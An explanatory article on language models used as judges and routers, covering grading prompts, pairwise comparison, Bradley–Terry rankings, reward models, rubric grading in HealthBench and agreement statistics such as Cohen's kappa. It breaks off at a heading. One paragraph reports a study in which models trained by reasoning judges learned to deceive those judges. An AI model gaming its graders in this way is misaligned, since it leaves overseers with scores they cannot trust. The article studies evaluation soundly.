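# Language models as judges and routers: grading answers and choosing which model gives them

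## What judges and routers do

A large language model takes in text and writes text in reply. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade, compare or classify the outputs of other models. A router picks which of several models will answer a request before any of them has answered. Some routers are language models themselves, while others are small classifiers or a few hand-written rules.

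A judge is often an ordinary chat model given instructions for grading. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the procedure as a formula, E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the thing to grade, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template with the grading instructions), and ⊕ joins the two into one input. P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula would fit almost any other use of a language model. A verdict is generated text, so it can go wrong in the same ways as other generated text. Because the basic procedure doesn't guarantee reliability, Gu and colleagues give a second formula that adds validation steps to the first.

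### One request

Suppose an online shop runs its help desk on two models, a cheap one and a strong one. A customer writes that one of her two lamps arrived broken and asks whether she can still return it, since she has thrown away the box.

If the shop uses a router, the router estimates from this message alone how hard the question is, or which model is likelier to get it right, and forwards the message to a model on that basis. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines routing by this single decision and contrasts it with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over if the answer looks inadequate. In the shop's case, the cheap model might reply that customers can return goods within 30 days. An automatic check then estimates whether the reply is adequate. This reply ignores the missing box, so a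 good check would fail it and the cascade would pass the request to the stronger model, a step known as escalation.

When a cascade escalates, the shop pays for two answers and the customer waits for both. But the cascade bases its decision on an actual answer, which a router never has. *Doing More with Less*, a survey of the field by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, found that most current methods decide before any model generates an answer, and that this generally uses fewer resources.

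The judge can come in at two places. It can serve as the cascade's check, grading the reply while the customer waits. It can also work after the fact: the shop's staff collect last week's conversations and have a judge compare each reply with the returns policy, so as to learn how often each model gets such questions right. (Cost is only one reason to switch models. Safety is another, as with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, where many cybersecurity and biology queries that trip a safeguard go to a less capable model.)

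### Why a model does the grading

The simplest way to score an answer by machine is to compare it with a key. This works for multiple-choice questions, and code can be checked even better by running it against tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, recommends such checks where they fit because they are fast, cheap and reproducible. Free-text answers are harder to score this way. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example in which the key reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model answers "the FBI" or "F.B.I." An exact-match rule rejects both, while a looser rule that accepts any answer containing "FBI" also accepts the wrong answer "anyone but the FBI".

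*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested AI models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. Each model answered each question twice, once without the governing rule and once with it. In an early version of the results, a model got the question wrong both times in 168 cases, apparently unable to apply a rule it had been given. Epstein checked most of the questions behind these cases by hand and found that the models had often given the right answer in a different form. One had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another had written the range 2–6 with a dash where the key had a hyphen.

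A more forgiving matching rule would not have helped much. Nine of the questions accounted for 107 of the failures, and Epstein found that a program ignoring capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have accepted only 25 of those answers. Most of the rest were paraphrases. Epstein kept the exact matching but rewrote the nine questions as multiple choice, and the failures on them fell from 107 to 16. Some of that fall reflects fairer scoring, and some must be because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

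Epstein deliberately kept language models out of the grading, objecting that a model grader has failure modes of its own, which benchmark papers rarely report. The objection is fair, but without a model judge, the test-writer must restrict the questions to those a simple program can mark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) criticizes this restriction in mathematics, where some benchmarks admit only problems whose answers are numbers or expressions that algebra software can parse. This leaves out much of the subject. The project behind that paper instead used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, as a judge, prompting it to find the final answer in each solution and decide whether it was equivalent to the known one.

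*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest measurement of what matching misses, using 6,191 riddles that native speakers wrote in 51 languages. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The key is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. Native speakers accepted *Schicksalstag der Deutschen* ("the Germans' day of fate"), which an exact match rejects. They rejected "9. November" because the riddle asked for the day's name, not its date. A grader needs some understanding of the question to judge both answers correctly.

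Across 28 model configurations, exact matching missed about 47% of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues finally scored as correct. Weaker models generally gained more when their answers were reviewed, so exact matching tended to exaggerate the gap between weak and strong models. The ranking also changed, with one configuration of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 moving from fifth place to third. Relying on exact matching could therefore lead someone to reject a cheap model that is good enough.

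Longer texts may have no answer key to match. Before language models could grade, researchers scored translations and summaries with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. Gu and colleagues point out that these formulas are quick and consistent but do poorly on tasks such as story generation, because two good stories may share hardly any phrases.

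People can grade all of this, and their verdicts remain the standard against which developers check a judge. They are slow and expensive, though. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising lawyers to assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The lawyers produced 3,069 judgments, and Yang and colleagues value their time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. (Much of the work was unpaid. The figure assumes $1,000 an hour for lawyers who came through partner law firms and $125 an hour for those who came through a data company.)

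Grading takes far more labour when the answers are long. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, ten PhD-level annotators checked 12 reports against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This gave them 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion to label. Two annotators labelled each pair independently and a third settled disagreements, which makes at least 7,390 labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the 2,304 reports in the benchmark's full evaluation. The model calls cost $629 in total, about 27 cents per report.

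The ratio of $16 to 27 cents doesn't measure the saving, because the lawyers and the model did different work, and the 27 cents excludes the cost of writing the criteria and checking the judge against people. Still, having people grade all 2,304 reports in the same detail would have taken well over a million labels, and nobody was going to pay for that. Many projects divide the work. For the riddles, simple rules settled the exact matches and a few other clear cases, native speakers labelled 68,067 distinct answers, and two judges scored most of the rest. A score counted only when both judges gave the same one.

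### Why there is a choice of model

Providers sell several models because requests differ in difficulty and customers differ in what they will pay. Bigger models handle harder problems, but they cost more to run and are usually slower. Anthropic is a convenient example, since it publishes the prices of its whole range on one page. It charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English, and it charges separately for the tokens a model receives and the tokens it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives these figures for its current models:

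| Model | Price per million tokens received | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

The price rises 80-fold from top to bottom. A million requests of 1,000 tokens, each with a 500-token reply, would cost $350 on Haiku and $28,000 on Fable. For prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, Haiku costs five times as much, which narrows the gap to 16-fold. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page recommends the small model for routing requests as well as for bulk work such as summarising and classifying text, so the cheapest model in the range may be the one that routes requests to the others.

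The price per token can be misleading. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* advises customers to start with the most intelligent model generally available, on the grounds that it often costs less per task because it needs fewer attempts and less thinking to get the work right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that advice, but it can be correct. Opus costs twice as much per token as Sonnet, so it is cheaper on any job it finishes with fewer than half the tokens Sonnet would use. Haiku would have to use more than 80 times as many tokens as Fable for Fable to be cheaper, which is very unlikely on a short question that gets a single reply. The case for sending easy requests to a cheap model is therefore strongest for short questions and weakest for long jobs where the two models are close in price.

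Price is also an unreliable guide to which model is better. On the Australian clinical questions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at about $0.75 per million tokens, answered 79.6% correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, at $5 to $10, scored 83.9% and 83.2%, but there were too few questions for Epstein to statistically separate either of them from Gemini. Two other cheap models, at about $0.15, scored 53.3%. The price comparison is coarse because Epstein recorded a single list price per model, but a buyer who chose by price alone, without grading the answers, could have overpaid or ended up with a poor model.

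### Where routers get their estimates

Choosing a model requires an estimate of how good its answer will be, or already is. A router makes this estimate before it has seen an answer, usually by learning from past requests whose answers have been graded. A cascade estimates the quality of an answer it already has. Programs grade answers when the correct answer is known or the output is code that either runs or fails, and people sometimes supply grades. Judges are a main source of grades for the rest.

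RouteLLM, one of the systems that Moslem and Kelleher describe, chooses between a strong and a weak model by predicting the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak one's. Its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Adding comparisons made by a judge improved the router substantially. Two other systems in the survey, Hybrid-LLM and Arch-Router, learned entirely from preferences that a language model had generated. If that model favored long answers, for example, the router may well have learned the same bias.

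### An example with 100 questions

An invented example shows what routing can gain and lose. Two models answer the same 100 questions. The cheap model costs 1 unit per question and the strong model costs 10. We assume for now that every grade is correct.

| Which model answers correctly | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 78 |
| Only the strong model | 14 |
| Only the cheap model | 2 |
| Neither | 6 |

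The cheap model answers 78 + 2 = 80 questions correctly, and running it on everything costs 100 units. The strong model answers 78 + 14 = 92 correctly and costs 1,000 units. Moving all the traffic to the strong model therefore adds 12 correct answers for 900 more units, or 75 units per additional correct answer. Most of the extra money goes to the 78 questions that the cheap model would have got right anyway, and some goes to the 6 that both models get wrong.

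The table can't be worked out from the two totals alone. The models would also score 80 and 92 if both got the same 80 questions right, the strong model alone got another 12, and neither got the other 8. The cheap model would then never beat the strong one, so no way of choosing between them could score above 92, whereas a perfect choice would score 94 with the figures in the table. To know which situation it is in, a company needs a verdict on each model's answer to each question, 200 in all. If the answers are free text, most of those verdicts will probably come from a judge.

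## How a model is made to grade an answer

To get those 200 verdicts, the company needs a procedure that turns each answer into a grade a program can count. Take the help desk again. Its staff want to know how often the cheap model's replies fit the returns policy, so for each reply they send a judge a prompt like this one:

> You are checking replies from an online shop's help desk. Decide whether the reply below correctly answers the customer's question under the returns policy. Ignore the reply's tone and length. First explain your decision in two or three sentences. Then write a last line that contains only "Verdict: PASS" or "Verdict: FAIL".
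>
> Returns policy: Customers can return goods within 30 days of delivery. Damaged goods do not need their original packaging.
>
> Customer's question: One of my two lamps arrived broken. Can I still return it if I have thrown away the box?
>
> Reply to grade: Customers can return goods within 30 days.

The judge might write:

> The customer wants to know whether she can return a broken lamp without its box. Under the policy she can, but the reply gives only the time limit and leaves her question unanswered.
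>
> Verdict: FAIL

### From prompt to recorded verdict

The instructions set a single question and tell the judge to disregard tone and length, though judges don't always comply. The material includes the policy so that the judge doesn't have to guess what the shop allows. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that a judge could lose track of an earlier answer when each turn of a conversation came in a separate prompt. Putting the whole conversation into one prompt largely solved this. The material can also be visual. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026), a judge compared slides as page images and videos as evenly spaced frames.

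The prompt asks for the explanation before the verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The explanation can therefore change the verdict, rather than only justify one already given.

An ordinary program then looks for the line that begins "Verdict:" and records the word after it. This step, called parsing, fails more often than one might expect. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge whose score on JudgeBench, a test of difficult pairs of answers, fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when each output was limited to 4,096 tokens. Some outputs hit the limit before reaching a verdict. If the shop's program counted a missing verdict as a FAIL, it would lower the help desk's score because of a fault in the judge.

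The last step is to aggregate the verdicts. The staff might report the share of replies that passed. They could also collect several verdicts on each reply and combine them. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes doing this with weighted averages, majority votes, or panels of models that discuss the case until they agree.

### Comparing two answers

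In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Some prompts force a choice, and others allow a tie. Gu and colleagues also describe a version with four options, which splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

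This format is good at picking up small differences. A judge that would give two replies 8 out of 10 each may still see that one is clearer. But a win doesn't show whether the winner is good. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas must cost more than both. Both answers were "false", which is wrong. GPT-4, the judge, called both accurate and preferred one for its clarity, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked separately. A judge that noticed the mistake could only have declared a tie, unless it had a "both bad" option.

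If the strong model wins 70% of comparisons on questions the cheap model answers adequately, a router trained on those wins would send too much traffic to the strong model.

Pairwise comparison also takes many more calls to the judge as models are added, because n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly with the square of n. Six models make 15 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders on 80 questions takes 2,400 calls, compared with 480 if the judge scores each answer once. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which take 30,400 calls instead of 1,600. Adding a twenty-first model would take another 3,200.

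### From wins to a ranking

One way to save calls is to judge only some of the pairs and let a statistical model fill in the rest. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose a judge compares model A with model B 30 times, and A wins 20. It compares B with C 40 times, and B wins 30. A and C never meet. A beat B by 2 to 1, so its strength must be twice B's, and B beat C by 3 to 1, so its strength must be three times C's. If we set C's strength at 1, B's is 3 and A's is 6. The predicted probability that A would beat C is then 6/7, or about 86%. When every pair has met, the results rarely fit one set of strengths exactly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

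Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, also give the formula in terms of logarithms. With uᵢ = log sᵢ,

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Only the difference between two competitors enters the formula. A ranking therefore can't show whether even the best model is good enough to use.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, simple win ratios did almost as well as Bradley–Terry when judges had compared all pairs. Bradley–Terry had a small but consistent advantage when they had compared only some. It also avoids a weakness of Elo ratings, which are used in chess and depend on the order of the games because they change after each one. Ties need a workaround, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026)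 counts each as half a win for both sides.

The model assumes that a consistent order exists. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time over the same number of comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A judge could produce such a cycle by rewarding detail in one comparison and accuracy in another.

Recording only which answer won also discards information, since a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that uses the judge's probability of preferring each answer. A judge's probabilities are also useful when it grades one answer at a time.

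### Scoring one answer

In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score or a yes-or-no verdict. The number of judgments grows only in proportion to the number of models, and the shop can use the results to estimate how many replies are acceptable, which is what it wants to know. But the scale is coarse and somewhat arbitrary. Two answers of different quality may both get an 8, and Zheng and colleagues warn that scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

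Token probabilities can make the scale finer. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that for one reply the judge puts 0.6 on "4" and 0.4 on "5", while for another it puts 0.6 on "4", 0.3 on "3" and 0.1 on "2". If the judge writes the likeliest token, both replies get a 4. The expected score weights each possible score x by its probability p(x):

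expected score = Σ x · p(x).

The first reply now gets 4.4 and the second 3.5. For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". If the "yes" tokens have 0.60 and the "no" tokens 0.20, with the rest going to irrelevant tokens, the result is 0.75. This measures how strongly the model leans towards writing "yes", which may differ from the chance that "yes" is correct.

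Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the expected score more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time and without explanation, using the expected score raised its accuracy at identifying the better answer on the RewardBench test from 84% to 88%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those.

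Their results complicate the advice to explain first. A short explanation made the judge commit itself, which narrowed the spread of probabilities and left less for the expected score to use. When judges gave scores, dropping the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Small models that had to name a winner outright usually did worse without it. (Three of the four judges were general chat models, and the explanations were brief. Judges trained to reason at length, which we come to below, may behave differently.)

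More recent work supports the use of expected scores but not any particular scale. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. They also pooled the probabilities of six small judges. Equal weights gave an average rank correlation of 0.304 with human scores, and weights that a small network chose for each example raised this to 0.383. The best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, so choosing one judge carefully achieved about half of that gain. All three correlations are low.

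Expected scores also require access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives. Without that access, a developer can ask the judge the same question several times and average the scores, but this costs several times as much.

### Grading against a reference answer

A judge can also be misled by the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade two answers to a problem about a man who buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One of the answers was $295. GPT-4 listed the three amounts correctly, wrote that they added up to $295 and declared that answer correct. It got the right total, $280, when it solved the problem by itself.

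Reference-guided grading puts a correct or trusted solution in the judge's prompt. In a test on ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, but it still often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put that solution in the judge's prompt, the failures fell to 3. Current models would not make these arithmetic mistakes, but they could probably still fail in the same way on questions near the limit of what they can solve.

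When a judge is given a reference answer, it grades whether other answers agree with the reference, which is narrower than grading whether they are good. An error in the reference makes the grade of every answer compared with it unreliable. For essays or advice, where many different answers would do, a single reference may lead the judge to mark down good ones.

### Reward models and judges trained to reason

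The judge described so far is an ordinary model given instructions, often called a prompted judge. Developers also train models specifically to grade, mostly because they need large numbers of grades while training other models.

The older kind is the scalar reward model, which outputs a number and no text. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, explain, developers usually start from a language model and add a layer that converts its internal state into a single score r. They train it on pairs of answers with a known preference, using the loss

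−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)).

Training uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with answers as the competitors. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The resulting grader is quick and convenient, but its output doesn't include reasons for the score.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a generative and a non-generative reward model from the same small model and the same data. The generative one was much better at picking the better of two answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used its probabilities as scores to train another model. It was more useful for training when they used it to compare the answers with one another and rewarded each answer for the number of others it beat.

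The newest kind of judge is trained to reason before it gives a verdict. For *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta made 22,000 pairs of answers without any human ratings. They got the worse answers to chat requests by having a model answer distorted versions of the requests, and for mathematics they used solutions with wrong results. They had the judge write out its reasoning and rewarded it for choosing the better answer. A further reward scheme required it to choose correctly with the two answers shown in either order.

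On a broad set of preference tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the same base model with prompting alone and 67.5% for the best scalar reward model tested. Taking a majority vote over 32 attempts added only 0.8 points to J1's score. On JudgeBench, training raised the score more, from 48.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a much bigger general reasoning model without this training, scored 68.9% there, so a stronger model can help more than special training.

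A more accurate judge may not be better for training other models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained small judges of creative writing to imitate a larger one. Training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, and reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. But when the small judges were used to train other models to write stories, the larger judge rated the models trained with answer-only judges higher in seven of eight matched settings.

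Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got nearly the opposite result. Models trained by reasoning judges scored far higher under their reference judge than models trained by non-reasoning ones, largely because they had learned to deceive judges. The reasoning judges had first learned from the reference judge's written reasoning, which proved essential, whereas Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts alone. That may explain the difference, although the tasks and training methods differed too.

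### Rubrics and the case of HealthBench

A single score for a long answer doesn't show what was wrong with it. A rubric breaks the grade into separate criteria. For the lamp, the shop might award 5 points if the reply confirms that the customer can return it without the box, 2 points if it explains how, and −5 if it promises something the policy doesn't offer. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. The cheap model's reply gets 0 out of 7, and the staff can see why. But a rubric misses whatever its writers left out, so a reply that gave the wrong return address would lose no points under this one.

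In HealthBench (2025), the best-documented large example, OpenAI uses its GPT-4.1 model to grade replies to health conversations against criteria written by physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives the totals as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or inaccurate content.

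To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians grade as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the released data, which contain 60,896 judgments by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each with a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Two to five physicians, usually two, marked each case.

The measure of agreement is macro-F1. For the label "met", F1 is

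2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the cases that both grader and physician mark as met, FP those that only the grader does, and FN those that only the physician does. A second F1 does the same for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Raw agreement would be misleading because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

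GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Two later papers also scored physicians against one another. On a random sample of 3,000 examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model from Google, and found 0.698 for the model and 0.672 for physicians. In both papers, the model matched an individual physician's marks slightly better than another physician did. This doesn't make the models better doctors, because a grader can score higher by staying close to the common view.

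The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so their common view was not always clear. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained little of this disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but were no higher where the medicine was uncertain. Better-written test cases might therefore help a little, though most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

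The check used only 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on, so it provides no direct evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of more specific ones.

Two graders that agree with physicians to a similar degree aren't necessarily interchangeable. *MeditronFO* compared its Gemma grades for one OpenAI model with the scores OpenAI had published. Gemma's grades were 6.4 points lower on the general criteria but higher on the full benchmark, where the model scored better at low reasoning effort under Gemma than at high effort under OpenAI's grader. No fixed correction can convert one set of scores into the other, so a HealthBench score means little unless the grader is named with it.

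*GAPS* (2025) objects to the criteria. Physicians wrote and weighted them by hand, with no formal link to medical evidence, so different items may reflect different personal standards. The test against physicians can't resolve this objection because it covered only whether a reply met a criterion, and a grader could apply every criterion perfectly and still give wrong advice a high score.

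## Agreement, consistency and correctness

Suppose the shop's staff grade 100 help-desk replies and then have the judge grade the same ones. They can count how often its verdicts match theirs, and they can run it again to count how often it gives the same verdict twice. Neither count shows whether the verdicts are right. If the staff have misread the returns policy, a judge that misreads it the same way will match them every time. A judge that passes every reply will be fully consistent, even if some of the replies are wrong.

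### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the chance agreement, which we would expect if each rater kept their own overall proportions of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative below that.

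Say the shop's check comes out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Staff fail | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the staff both pass 75 of the 100 replies and both fail 15, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. If each passed 80% of replies at random, both would pass a reply 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A judge that passed every reply would still agree with the staff on 80 of them, but its kappa would be 0 because its chance agreement would also be 0.80.

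In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge had to decide whether descriptions written by AI models were faithful. It matched the human labels on 102 of 105 descriptions, but its kappa was 0 because it called all 105 faithful, including the three inaccurate ones.

Kappa becomes erratic when one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their bounds, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two types that hardly ever occurred, even though raw agreement on those two was high. Those two kappas depended on a handful of cases, so they are weak evidence that the judge is good or bad.

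The choice of statistic can also decide whether a judge passes its check. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies with professional ones. Its plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name a measure. All four judges passed on raw agreement, with 0.79 to 0.91, but only one passed on kappa.

### The claim that judges match people

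The claim that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They had six models answer MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

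Both figures exclude ties. A comparison counted as a tie if GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped, so the 85% covers only comparisons on which it was consistent. Excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

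Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models GPT-4 was comparing, from about 70% when they were similar to close to 100% when one was far better. A company choosing between two similar models should expect agreement near 70%.

As with the HealthBench graders, GPT-4's small lead over people may only reflect how closely its choices match the majority view. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Two random people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 70% of the time. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The judgment may have included something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

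Newer judges have hardly improved on these figures. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 17 judges on 313 MT-Bench comparisons without ties. Fourteen were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, and three were ordinary language models with reasoning switched off. Each agreed with people 80% to 86% of the time. Reasoning might have helped a little, but no judge can score much higher when the people supplying the labels disagree this often.

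### Twenty-one judges on three tests

The largest comparison of judges is *Reliability without Validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers, with built-in reasoning switched off or tightly limited. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 2,981 pairs from RewardBench (one answer marked as better) and 350 pairs from JudgeBench (one answer correct, the other wrong). The table gives kappa for some of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

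| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
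| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| Range of all 21 | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the judges moved at least four places between the tests. Some of this movement is noise, because MT-Bench scores were so close that Llama was only 0.03 ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked ten places lower. The differences on JudgeBench are much too large to dismiss as noise. Someone who chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would have had one of the worst judges for telling a correct answer from a wrong one.

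A developer therefore needs human labels for the task at hand, which can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour and presents a method that needs fewer labels. Other language models first score every item, which is cheap. The method then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement on the full set. People label only that subset. This cut the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with labelling a random subset. The method works only to the extent that disagreements between models resemble disagreements between models and people.

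### How much of the agreement is luck?

Norman and colleagues' main conclusion is that raw agreement greatly exaggerates how well judges can tell answers apart. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

Those two numbers don't fit together if they describe the same comparisons. We can rearrange the formula to find the chance agreement they imply:

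pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.69.

Chance agreement should be about 0.5 when two verdicts are roughly equally common, and about 0.33 when three are. Norman and colleagues assume 0.33, at which a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77.

More than half of the 34-point gap between raw agreement (0.85) and kappa (0.511) probably arises because only kappa includes ties. The paper's definition of raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but its definition of kappa does not, and its MT-Bench labels include "tie". The paper doesn't state that kappa includes ties, but the numbers support it. If chance agreement is about 0.33, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 0.67, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is then about 16 points.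 Leaving ties out of both figures gives a similar gap of about 15 points, from 0.85 to about 0.70.

Human ties can't explain every implausible value, because JudgeBench has none and the same calculation still gives Gemini a chance agreement of 0.77 there. For 17 of the 21 judges on JudgeBench, it gives a plausible 0.50 to 0.55. The raw agreement figures may also leave out comparisons that the judge called a tie or failed to decide.

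Even if the kappa values are correct, judges with a kappa of 0.5 were doing roughly as well as people on questions where people often differ. Human voters in the 2023 study agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which works out at a kappa of about 0.45. Judges and people both agree more when the question is clearer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether a response broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

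### Being right

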